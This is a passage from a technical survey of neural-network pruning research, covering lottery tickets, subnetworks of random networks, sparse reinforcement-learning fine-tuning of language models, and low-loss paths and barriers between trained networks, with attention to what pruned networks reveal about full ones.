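| Conv-4 | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
| Conv-6 | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

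As before, redrawing the weights slowed learning. But at moderate levels of pruning, the redrawn versions of Conv-2 and Conv-4 kept or improved their accuracy, so part of the benefit there may come from the mask alone.

The recipe failed on deeper networks at their usual learning rates. VGG-19 has 20 million weights, and at its standard rate of 0.1 the pruned networks did no better when trained from their original starting weights than from new random ones. At a rate of 0.01 the original weights did help, but the subnetworks stayed slightly below the full network's accuracy. Raising the rate gradually from zero to 0.1 over the first 10,000 steps produced winning tickets as small as 1.5% of the full network. For ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, a gradual increase to 0.03 also worked, but Frankle and Carbin found no setting that produced winning tickets at 0.1.

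They also confirmed another group's finding that VGG-19 can still match the full network after up to 80% of its weights are removed and the rest are retrained from new random values. Lucky starting weights are therefore unnecessary at moderate sparsity in a network this large, but they start to matter when little spare capacity is left.

For large networks, researchers now usually reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of to θ₀, as *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) explains. The same paper counts a subnetwork as a winning ticket if its accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the full network's, which is a weaker condition than a′ ≥ a. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020), Evci, Ioannou and colleagues removed 80% of the weights of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and reset the rest to their values from step 5,000. The resulting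 subnetwork reached 75.75% accuracy, a point below the full network's 76.75%, so whether it counts as a winning ticket depends on which definition is used. The same kind of sparse network reached only about 70.6% when trained from fresh random weights. Their attempt with VGG-16 failed completely.

*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues, 2026) also found tickets in Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Performance again declined at very high sparsity.

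### What the mask and the starting weights contribute

Restoring the original weights restores their sizes, signs and arrangement, and any of these might explain the benefit. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested these properties separately on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They drew new values, shuffled the old values within each layer, or gave all the weights in a layer the same absolute value. Each change made the tickets train worse when the signs were random, but every version did much better when each weight kept its original sign. Networks with the original signs trained about as well as the original tickets even when all the weights in a layer had the same absolute value.

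Freezing the removed weights at their random starting values usually did more harm than setting them to zero, which would not be expected if those weights were simply unimportant. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the mask helps because pruning tends to select weights that were already moving toward zero, so setting them to zero completes a change that training had begun. To test this, they set removed weights to zero if they had shrunk during training and froze the rest at their starting values. These networks matched the usual tickets at low levels of pruning and beat them at high levels. Freezing the weights that had shrunk and setting the rest to zero gave worse performance than treating all the removed weights the same way, whether by freezing them or setting them to zero.

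A ticket therefore starts with a good deal of information from earlier training runs. Its weights go back to their initial random values, but its mask records which weights training had made small. Frankle and Carbin found that the surviving weights moved further during training than the others, so a ticket's weights do not necessarily start near their final values.

Zhou and colleagues found that a mask can improve an untrained network, as expected if masking does part of what training does. An untrained network classifies about 10% of MNIST digits correctly, which is chance. Accuracy rose to about 80% with a mask that kept, at their initial values, the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign. When they optimized the mask directly, left the weights untrained and rescaled each layer to make up for the missing connections, accuracy reached 98.0%, compared with 97.7%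 from ordinary training of the weights.

### Subnetworks of random networks

Such results led to a "strong" lottery ticket hypothesis, in which a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training of its weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) motivate it with a counting argument in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is about (1 − q)^S. S grows so fast with the network's width that this chance approaches zero. The argument is heuristic because subnetworks share weights and so are not independent.

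To find good subnetworks, they gave each weight a score and used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. Gradient descent then changed the scores and left the weights alone. For the weight w from neuron u to neuron v, the update is

s ← s − α (∂L/∂I_v) Z_u w,

where α is the step size, I_v is the input to neuron v and Z_u is the output of neuron u. The score rises if this connection pushes v's input in the direction that lowers the loss. Unused weights get updates too, so they can return to the subnetwork.

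In an ImageNet experiment, the best subnetwork found in an untrained Wide ResNet-50 kept 20.6 million of its 69 million weights and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. The untrained network's weights had random signs and, within each layer, the same magnitude. Training the full Wide ResNet-50 gave a higher accuracy of 78.1%.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, obtained similar results in translation. They made the different layers of a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, by applying several masks to one random weight matrix. With pretrained word embeddings, the masked network reached 98% of a small trained Transformer's translation score on one benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another.

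Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof of the strong version in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They showed that for any target network with ReLU activations, bounded weights and depth l, a random network of depth 2l and sufficient width contains, with high probability, a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's on every input of length at most one. The extra depth provides intermediate neurons, and the proof approximates each weight of the target using those whose random incoming and outgoing weights have about the right product. The required width grows only polynomially in the size of the target and 1/ε, but it is still very large.

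Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the width a random network needs for pruning to approximate a target network. They matched each target weight with a sum of several random weights instead of a single one. Suppose the target weight is 0.3 and random weights are uniform between −1 and 1. A random weight has a 1% chance of falling within 0.01 of the target, so a match takes about 100 draws on average. But ten random weights have 1,024 subsets, and on average about six of these have a sum within 0.01 of 0.3. Each additional weight doubles the number of subsets, so making the match ten times as precise takes only three or four more weights. For a target network of width d and depth l, a random network of width proportional to d log(dl/ε) is enough to approximate it within error ε, for a fixed probability of failure. They also proved that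 two-layer networks need a width of at least order d log(1/ε), which leaves little room for improvement in the two-layer case.

These theorems concern what a random network can represent, not how easily it trains. In Pensia and colleagues' result, the same random network contains approximations to every target of the given size, including one that labels digits correctly and one that labels them all wrongly. Everything specific to the task is therefore in the mask, and finding the mask still takes a search. Ramanujan and colleagues searched by running gradient descent on labelled images for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding the best mask in general, because it would also solve the hard problem of finding the best small network. The strong version of the hypothesis replaces a search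 over weights with a search over masks, but does not explain why either search succeeds.

The proofs also don't help with verification, even though they bound the approximation error by ε on every permitted input, as a worst-case certificate requires. If we take a trained network as the target, the matching subnetwork in Malach and colleagues' construction has as many active weights as the target, up to a constant factor, so it would be no easier to analyse.

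### How much a ticket shares with the network it came from

Evci and colleagues tested whether a trained ticket reaches a new solution or returns to that of the pruned network that supplied its mask. They used a 95% sparse network on MNIST and an 80% sparse ResNet-50 on ImageNet. After training, the ResNet-50 tickets were about five times as close to the pruned network in parameter space as networks trained with the same mask from fresh random weights. There was no loss barrier along the straight line between the ticket and the pruned network, but there was one between the randomly initialized networks and the pruned network.

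They also measured the share of test images on which each kind of network disagreed with the pruned one:

| Network compared with the pruned one | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Winning ticket | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, fresh random weights | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| Separately trained and pruned network | 2.0% | 16.2% |

Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the pruned solution. Their MNIST results strongly support this. The ticket matched the pruned network nearly as closely as retraining allows, since even resuming training from the pruned network itself produced a network that disagreed with it on 0.8% of images. The resemblance is weaker on ImageNet, where the ticket and the pruned network had similar accuracies (75.73% and 75.60%) but gave different answers on almost one image in ten.

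These figures do not compare the ticket with the full network, which is the comparison needed to judge whether findings about the ticket hold for the full network. On ImageNet, the ticket's disagreement with the full network could be as large as 9.4% plus the pruned network's disagreement with the full network.

Tickets that are more accurate than the full network must behave differently from it. The best Conv-4 ticket was 3.5 points more accurate, so the two networks must have given different answers on at least 3.5% of the test images. This difference counts as a success under the definition of a winning ticket, but it is a problem for anyone using the ticket to study the full network, because tests of the ticket would miss the full network's extra mistakes.

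*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) selects masks for agreement instead of accuracy, by keeping the sparse network's output probabilities close to the dense network's. On CIFAR-10, with 99.3% of a 20-layer residual network's weights removed, this method found a ticket with 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes. Iterative pruning with weights reset to an early point in training reached 68.3% in 95.2 minutes. But a similar 20-layer network in Frankle and Carbin's work reached 90.5% without pruning. If the full network here was about as accurate, it and the new ticket would disagree on at least 16% of images. The method also chooses the mask near the start of training, so the outputs can still diverge afterwards.

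Findings about what particular neurons do in a pruned network may also fail to hold for the full one. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied toy networks in which they could identify the code, or pattern of weights, that represents each feature. Retrained tickets often used the same family of codes as the full network but placed it on a different row of the weight matrix. In those cases, a finding that the ticket represents a certain kind of feature could hold for the full network, but a finding about which neuron represents it would not.

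### Fine-tuning a small part of a language model

Since 2025, researchers have looked for similar subnetworks in language models that are already trained. After pretraining a model on text, developers often fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, which makes answers with high rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this stage and found that about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, 14% had changed after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, usually changed far more of the weights.

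They then repeated two training runs, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. Every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value from the original run. Average scores rose slightly, for example from 69.8% to 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems. Either random variation or the tiny differences in the weights must therefore have changed whether the answer was marked correct on at least 2.4% of the problems, so closely matching weights do not by themselves show that two models' outputs match.

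Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed weights spread almost evenly over nearly all the weight matrices, so they are not a separate module. How many weights count as changed depends on the test. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test adapted to bfloat16, the 16-bit number format common in this kind of training, and finds that 36% to 92% of weights stay unchanged in reinforcement learning, compared with a typical range of 0.6% to 18.8% in supervised fine-tuning.

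Rounding explains much of the difference between the gradients and the recorded changes. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value. A change registers only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, which is about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. A typical step is around 0.000003, so the stored value changes only after about 13 such steps in the same direction. They cite another group's finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. The small number of changed weights is therefore partly a result of the number format and does not show that the reward signal applied only to those weights.

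### Many subnetworks that work equally well

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether it matters which weights change. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a random 1% of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models, on mathematics or a name-sorting task, and froze the rest. They repeated this with 20 independent random selections of weights and report that all 20 succeeded, although elsewhere they say "nearly all" matched or beat full fine-tuning.

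Adewuyi and colleagues found that the overlap between two masks was only 0.5% of their union. This is what we would expect from two random 1% subsets, which share about 0.01% of all the weights and together cover about 1.99%. In the model with 490 million weights, each mask left about 4.9 million trainable, and any two masks shared about 49,000 of these. Performance stayed close to that of full fine-tuning with as few as about 0.05% of the weights trainable, but fell sharply at 0.01%.

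Their explanation is that each step of this kind of training changes the model's behaviour only slightly, and that few directions in parameter space matter for that change. They estimated about 44 such directions in one model. If each direction involves a little of nearly every weight, almost any large random subset of weights can produce the required movement, much as 44 equations in millions of unknowns usually have many solutions. This explains why different masks succeed but not why they fail at the point they do, since at 0.01% the model still has about 49,000 trainable weights, over a thousand times the estimated number of directions.

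The evidence comes from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 100 to 150 steps. At 1% of the weights, the sparse runs used a learning rate a hundred times that of full fine-tuning and collapsed more often. Adewuyi and colleagues also note that random masks had failed in earlier work on image tasks, where careful pruning was necessary. Still, if all 20 masks did succeed, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of random masks would succeed in the same set-up.

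If a researcher trains only a set A of weights and the model becomes better at mathematics, the experiment shows only that changing those weights is sufficient for the improvement. It does not show that A is the mechanism behind the improvement in a fully fine-tuned model, because training a nearly disjoint set B, or most other random sets, would give the same result. To call A the mechanism, the researcher would need evidence from the fully fine-tuned model, for example that undoing the changes to A removes the new ability while undoing equally large changes elsewhere does not.

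Full fine-tuning tends to change the same weights each time. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. But the random masks suggest that training other weights could have worked just as well. A circuit found in a model trained through one mask could be absent from a model trained through another, even if the two models have equal scores.

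Despite their name, the subnetworks in these fine-tuning experiments are full networks, because the frozen weights keep their pretrained values and contribute to every output. A lottery ticket, by contrast, runs without its removed weights, which are set to zero. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise warn that a sparse update does not imply a sparse model. Verifying the model with 4.9 million trained weights would still require analysing all 490 million.

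## Experiments on low-loss paths between trained networks

A pruned network is a point in the same parameter space as its full network, with many coordinates set to zero. A low-loss path between the two points does not by itself show that both networks found the same solution. The first experiments on such paths used pairs of full networks trained from different random starting weights. Two trained networks have mode connectivity if a low-loss path joins them, and linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low along the straight line between them.

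### Straight lines and error barriers

The straight line between two networks with weights W₁ and W₂ consists of the averages αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1. If E(W) is the error rate of the network with weights W, the error barrier on this line is

max_α E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)].

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the image classifier VGG-16 twice on CIFAR-10. The two networks had test errors of 6.87% and 7.01%, but on the straight line between their weights the error rose to 90%, which is chance level for ten categories. The barrier, measured from the two networks' average error, was about 83 percentage points. For two kinds of residual network, the error peaked at 80% and 66%.

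One reason averaging fails is that neurons in the same position can do different jobs in the two networks. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases computes f(x) = v₁φ(w₁x) + v₂φ(w₂x). With w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), f(x) = x, because the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Swapping the neurons gives w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1) without changing the function. But averaging the weights of these two networks makes all four weights zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

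A curved path doesn't help in a network this small. Computing f(x) = x takes one neuron with positive w and one with negative w. To change sign, w₁ must pass through zero, where only one working neuron is left. A third neuron solves this by replacing the missing one during the swap. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) make the same argument in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* for a small network that computes the logical function XOR.

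### Finding curved paths

Large networks have many spare neurons, and in 2018 both groups independently found curved low-loss paths between them. Garipov and colleagues used a curve with one adjustable point B:

C(t) = (1 − t)²W₁ + 2t(1 − t)B + t²W₂.

The curve starts at W₁ when t = 0, ends at W₂ when t = 1, and bends toward B in between. To find a good B, they drew a random t at each step, computed the loss of the network with weights C(t) on a batch of examples, and moved B to lower that loss, keeping the endpoints fixed. On the curve between the two VGG-16 networks, the test error never exceeded 7.01%, so the barrier fell from 83 points to 0.07. The curve was 1.55 times as long as the straight line. Two straight segments meeting at a trained bend worked almost as well, with a highest error of 7.28%.

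Draxler and colleagues adapted a method that chemists use to find the easiest route between two states of a molecule. It starts with a chain of points on the straight line between two trained networks. Gradient descent lowers the loss at each point, but moves the points only at right angles to the path so that they don't slide down into the endpoints. The method also evens out the spacing at each step and adds points where the loss between neighbours is too high. If one path joins networks A and B and another joins B and C, the combined path joins A and C, and its highest loss is the higher of the two paths' maximums. The researchers could therefore replace bad paths with detours through other networks.

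They did this for ten trained networks of each design. Wider and deeper networks had lower barriers. On CIFAR-10, the test error along the path rose by 2.2 points in a one-layer convolutional network with 12 channels, by 1.4 points with 96 channels, and by at most 0.5 points in the deep networks. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with a hundred categories, the error rose more, by up to 2.2 points in the deep networks.

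Constant accuracy along a path would mean little by itself. Garipov and colleagues show that, in a ReLU network without normalization layers, one can shrink all the weights and biases toward zero so that the outputs shrink but the predicted labels stay the same. A path that shrinks one trained network to zero and then grows the other from zero therefore keeps accuracy high everywhere except at zero. The loss rises substantially along this path, but it stays nearly constant along the trained curves.

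The networks on a trained curve also give different answers from one another. For a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions of the two endpoints gave an error of 22.0%, and averaging over 50 networks along the path reduced it to 21.03%. The extra networks would not have helped if they had only repeated the endpoints' predictions. Draxler and colleagues found that any two of their deep networks had at most 70% of their misclassified images in common. Two such networks with 7% error must therefore give different answers on at least 2% of the test images, even though a path of almost constant loss joins them.

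Recent work extends these findings beyond image classifiers. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found low-loss paths between separately trained GPT-2 language models, including pairs trained with different optimizers, although the loss rose substantially along straight lines between them. They also constructed a narrow two-layer network in which the two optimizers reach zero-loss solutions with no zero-loss path between them. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) reported low-loss paths for an image generator and for a model that matches pictures with captions, though in some layers the path stopped slightly short of the intended endpoint.

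### When training settles on a region

Straight lines can work if the two networks share the beginning of their training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much shared training this takes, with a procedure they call instability analysis:

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end, with different random data orders and different random alterations of the images.
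3. Measure the error at 30 points on the straight line between the results, and compute the error barrier.

The network counts as stable at step k if the barrier is below two percentage points. After step k, small differences in data order no longer affect which linearly connected region a stable network reaches in training.

The small fully connected network for MNIST was stable from the start. In all the larger networks, copies made at step 0 ended up separated by a barrier where the error reached the level of random guessing, even though their starting weights were identical. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 became stable after 2,000 steps, about 3% of training, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet after 18 epochs, about 20%. Frankle and colleagues also checked whether later copies were stable only because they had less time to drift apart. They repeated the test on two of the networks with a full-length training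 run after every split, and the barriers hardly changed.

### Why some lottery tickets failed

Iterative magnitude pruning had found winning tickets in small networks but not in deeper ones at their usual learning rates. Frankle and colleagues applied instability analysis to the pruned networks too, at the highest sparsity where at least one resetting point gave full accuracy. The table shows how far each pruned network fell short of the full network when its weights were reset to their original random values, and when the full and pruned networks became stable.

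| Network | Shortfall in accuracy | Pruned network stable from | Full network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.1 points | Start | Start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | Step 500 | Step 2,000 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | Epoch 5 | Epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | Epoch 6 | Epoch 28 |

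The pruned networks reached full accuracy from their starting weights only when they were stable at those weights. The learning-rate changes that had made tickets work in deeper networks also made the pruned ResNet-20 and VGG-16 stable from the start.

This suggested resetting the surviving weights to their values at step k, after the network has become stable, rather than at step 0. The pruned networks in the last four rows matched the full networks' accuracy when rewound in this way to roughly the points at which they became stable. Because the rewound weights come from training the full network for k steps, they are no longer random, so Frankle and colleagues stop calling these subnetworks winning tickets.

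The link between stability and accuracy is a correlation, and it is weaker at mild sparsity. In ResNet-20, stability and full accuracy appeared at about the same rewinding point only when between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights remained. With more than 80% remaining, even randomly pruned networks reached full accuracy, and below 13.4% no rewinding point led to full accuracy. The error barrier is still a standard tool in this field, and *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) uses it to analyse winning tickets.

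### Whether pruning stays in the full network's region

Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruned and rewound networks over successive rounds and measured the barrier between each round's trained network and the next. They define the barrier slightly differently from the formula above, subtracting the weighted average of the two endpoint errors from the error at each point on the line. A steady rise from 8% to 12% therefore counts as no barrier, whereas the formula above would give two percentage points.

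At higher sparsities, consecutive networks had no barrier between them as long as both matched the full network's accuracy. When accuracy fell, a barrier appeared. But on ImageNet, there was a barrier between the first and last accurate networks, even though there was none between consecutive ones. Pruning can thus move a network out of its original linearly connected region through a series of small steps.

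The two-weight network vwx, with loss (vw − 1)², shows how this can happen. The points (2, ½), (1, 1) and (½, 2) all have zero loss. The loss peaks at about 0.016 on the line between the first two points, and also on the line between the last two. On the line between (2, ½) and (½, 2) it peaks at about 0.32, twenty times as high. If we count a loss of 0.02 as low, each neighbouring pair is linearly connected but the outer pair is not.

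Even the first round of pruning can produce a barrier. Paul and colleagues rewound to a point where the full network was not yet stable, so the full network and the first pruned one could end up in different regions. Both could still be accurate, since a network with 80% of its weights has many good solutions. Matching accuracies therefore don't guarantee a straight low-loss path between a pruned network and its full network.

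A mask confines training to a subspace in which the removed weights are zero. Paul and colleagues found that successful masks pick a subspace that meets the current low-error region, and that training from the rewinding point returns to that region. In the early rounds, the network stays in this region even before retraining. In later rounds, deleting the weights pushes it out and retraining brings it back. Where pruning succeeded, training still returned to the region after random disturbances at the rewinding point as large as the change caused by pruning.

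How much one round can remove depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose D weights remain, and pruning moves the network a distance R. Let rᵢ be the distance it could move in the i-th curvature direction before the error exceeded the tolerance. Treating the mask as a random subspace, Paul and colleagues estimate that the removable fraction is at most

(1/D) Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²).

A flat direction contributes nearly 1 to the sum and a steep one nearly 0. If 30% of the directions have rᵢ = 3R and the rest have rᵢ = R/3, the limit is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. The estimate was a good predictor of when random pruning would fail. Removing the smallest weights did slightly better, because these weights tend to lie along flatter directions. The landscape becomes steeper as pruning proceeds, which explains why repeated small cuts work better than a single large one.

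Two networks can disagree on many inputs even when no loss barrier separates them. Evci and colleagues found this on ImageNet when they compared lottery tickets with the pruned network that supplied their mask.

### Aligning two networks by permuting neurons

The barrier between the two networks that compute f(x) = x disappears if we renumber the neurons of one of them, since their weights then become identical. The same operation is available in larger networks. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write a network with one hidden layer as W₂η(W₁x), where η is the activation function. If a permutation matrix P reorders the rows of the first weight matrix, and its transpose reorders the columns of the second to match, the function stays the same:

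W₂Pᵀη(PW₁x) = W₂η(W₁x).

Weight matching searches for the permutations that bring one network's weights as close as possible to the other's. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that for sufficiently wide networks, some permutation almost always removes the barrier. Experiments have supported this in many settings, but *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work on CIFAR-10 had to widen ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16 by a factor of four before the barrier became small enough.

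Alignment also matters for interpretability, because a finding about neuron 17 in one network may apply to neuron 203 in another. If pruning leaves neurons with different incoming connections, they can no longer be swapped freely. Even so, Bürgin and colleagues show that two networks with the same mask can assign the same role to different neurons. When inputs are strongly correlated, a neuron can often compensate for a missing connection by using the others, as when neighbouring pixels reveal the value of a masked one. Two neurons with different connections can then still perform each other's roles on the inputs the network receives, though one of them may need larger weights.

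### Width without alignment

Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks, trained separately, can be averaged with little loss of accuracy without first permuting their units. At 16 times the usual width, the average of two VGG-11 networks was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the originals on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the usual width, the drop was 2.7 points. Weight matching gave larger barriers for these networks, at 7.0 and 5.1 points.

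The explanation is that each of these wide networks relies on a small share of its neurons, and the two shares hardly overlap. Suppose the network that computes f(x) = x has four hidden neurons. One trained copy uses the first two and the other uses the last two, with all other weights at zero. Averaging halves both the incoming and the outgoing weights, so each pair of neurons now contributes x/4, and the averaged network outputs x/2, half the correct value. In a classifier, the scale of the outputs affects the loss but not which label scores highest. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs before measuring the loss barrier, which then fell almost to zero as width increased.

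An evenly averaged network with L layers outputs approximately (½)^L times the sum of the two original networks' outputs, so it acts as an ensemble of the two. The straight path works here because the two computations do not interfere, even if they differ.

This result depends on strong weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks weights and leaves fewer neurons active. When Ito and colleagues reduced the penalty from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned. They tested only simple image tasks, using networks far wider than those normally used in practice.

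### Why training stays near one solution

In practice, training with stochastic gradient descent stays near one solution, although the noise might be expected to carry the network along any low-loss paths that lead away from it. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to changes in curvature along the paths.

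Their simplest model is a valley with loss ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the floor, x is the distance from the middle and g(y) is the curvature across the valley. The floor is level, so without noise nothing moves the network along it. Noise of strength T keeps pushing the network up the sides, to an average squared distance of T/g(y) from the middle. The sides slope slightly toward wider parts of the valley, where the curvature is lower, and this produces an average force in that direction proportional to −T g′(y)/g(y).

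To look for this force in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and found paths between them with the elastic-band method of Draxler and colleagues. The loss was often lower along the paths than at their ends, but the curvature was much higher. They then trained networks from points partway along a path, moving them back onto the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where this slightly raised the loss. Smaller batches and larger learning rates, both of which increase the noise, made them drift faster.

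Di Carlo and colleagues also split ResNet-20 runs at different points in training, as in instability analysis. With later splits, the loss barrier on the straight line between the two resulting networks faded first, while a bump in curvature remained. Crossing such a bump is very unlikely but not impossible. The evidence covers only paths that two methods produce, and other low-loss paths may have different curvature.

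### Networks that rely on different features

None of these experiments controlled which image features the networks learned to use. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by adding artificial cues to the images. In one data set, they added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, at a position that depended on the correct label. In another, they placed each CIFAR-10 image next to a picture of clothing, always matching the clothing category to the image's class. Such cues are easier to learn than the shapes of animals or vehicles, so networks trained with them tend to use them. Networks trained on images without cues have to use natural features.

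The researchers then changed one feature of the test images at a time by removing the cue, moving it to a random position, or keeping it and replacing the picture. A network is invariant to a change if the change does not increase its loss, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes. By this test, the networks trained with cues clearly differed from those trained without them. Randomizing the cue sharply reduced the accuracy of the networks trained with cues but had no effect on the others.

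Lubana and colleagues tried to join the two kinds of network and easily found low-loss paths using the one-bend curves of Garipov and colleagues. Straight lines failed, even after the researchers permuted the neurons to align the networks. Accuracy on the data used to find a curve stayed high along it, but accuracy on the altered images did not, so the features the networks relied on changed along the curve. Some path was to be expected, since earlier theorems imply that a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions if the network is wide enough. The experiment shows that such a simple curve can join networks that rely on such different features.

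Lubana and colleagues conjecture from the failure of the straight lines that two networks must be mechanistically different if no low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as permutation. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and support it with experiments on fine-tuning. They took networks that had learned to use the box and trained them further on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, the networks usually kept a barrier-free line to the original and still used the box whenever it was present. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped depending on the box.

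They turned this into a training method called connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier on the line back to the original network, and the other makes the internal representations of each category similar with and without the cue. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. Both methods fine-tuned on 2,500 images without cues, after initial training in which 60% of the images had the box.

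| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct label | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

A high score in the last row means that the network follows the box and ignores the picture. The two methods' accuracies differ by less than two points on images without a box. But two networks with the accuracies in the table must give different answers on at least 49.8% of the images with a randomly placed box. Measuring disagreement on ordinary images would not reveal this.

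Under the conjecture, a barrier suggests that two networks work differently, but the absence of a barrier does not show that they work alike, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. Suppose a model computes ax₁ + bx₂, and both features equal the desired output in all the training data. Every choice with a + b = 1 fits perfectly. The model with (a, b) = (1, 0) uses only the first feature, the model with (0, 1) uses only the second, and the loss is zero along the straight line between them. Given an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A pruned network could differ from its full network in the same way, and the difference would show only on inputs where the two features have different values.

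## Do winning tickets explain why large networks train easily?

Wide networks reach good solutions more reliably than narrow ones. Low-loss paths don't explain this, because they describe where training ends up. A popular explanation is the lottery ticket conjecture, which says that wide networks are more likely to contain a well-initialized subnetwork, or winning ticket. Frankle and Carbin, who proposed it, left open whether a winning ticket is necessary or sufficient for the whole network to succeed. Martinelli and colleagues nevertheless collected more than 30 passages from papers, blogs and lecture slides that use tickets to explain the success of large networks.

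The answer affects what we can learn from a pruned network. If the conjecture is right, the removed weights were only losing tickets, and the remaining subnetwork did all the learning. Otherwise, the removed weights may have shaped what the subnetwork learned.

### The case for the conjecture

Suppose a task needs four hidden neurons. A layer of 100 neurons contains 3,921,225 different groups of four. If each group had a one in 10,000 chance of starting with weights from which it could learn the task alone, the layer would contain about 392 such groups on average. These groups can explain why the wide network succeeds only if at least one still learns the task when it trains alongside the other 96 neurons. Most random starts must also contain such a group, which the average doesn't guarantee, because a few starts could contain very many and the rest none.

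In some simple settings, theorists can prove that extra width helps in roughly this way. Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024), in *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, studied a task based on the logical function XOR. The inputs form four clusters, two for each class, and no single straight boundary separates the classes. A network needs at least one neuron aligned with each cluster, so four neurons are the minimum. But if two of the four start out heading for the same cluster, another cluster has no neuron, and training does not correct this when the data has little noise.

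Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, had proved that a random start leads to a poor classifier with probability 29/32 in this task, and that this probability goes to zero as the network widens. A simple count gives the same figure. If each of four neurons is equally likely to move toward any of the four clusters, they cover all of them with probability 4!/4⁴ = 3/32. This rises to 78% with ten neurons and almost 99% with twenty. An extra neuron cannot undo the others' coverage, so four neurons that together cover all the clusters are enough here.

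Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved a similar result for a harder search problem. Each input is a list of n values, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k matter. Suppose n = 50 and k = 5, and each neuron starts with connections to two randomly chosen inputs. About one neuron in 122 is then connected to two relevant inputs, and these neurons can identify the relevant inputs from fewer examples. Apart from constant factors, the theorem requires about 100 neurons and 100 examples in this case. If each neuron starts with only one connection, ten neurons are enough, but the theorem then requires about 1,000 examples. Extra width can therefore substitute for data, because the neurons search many combinations of inputs in parallel.

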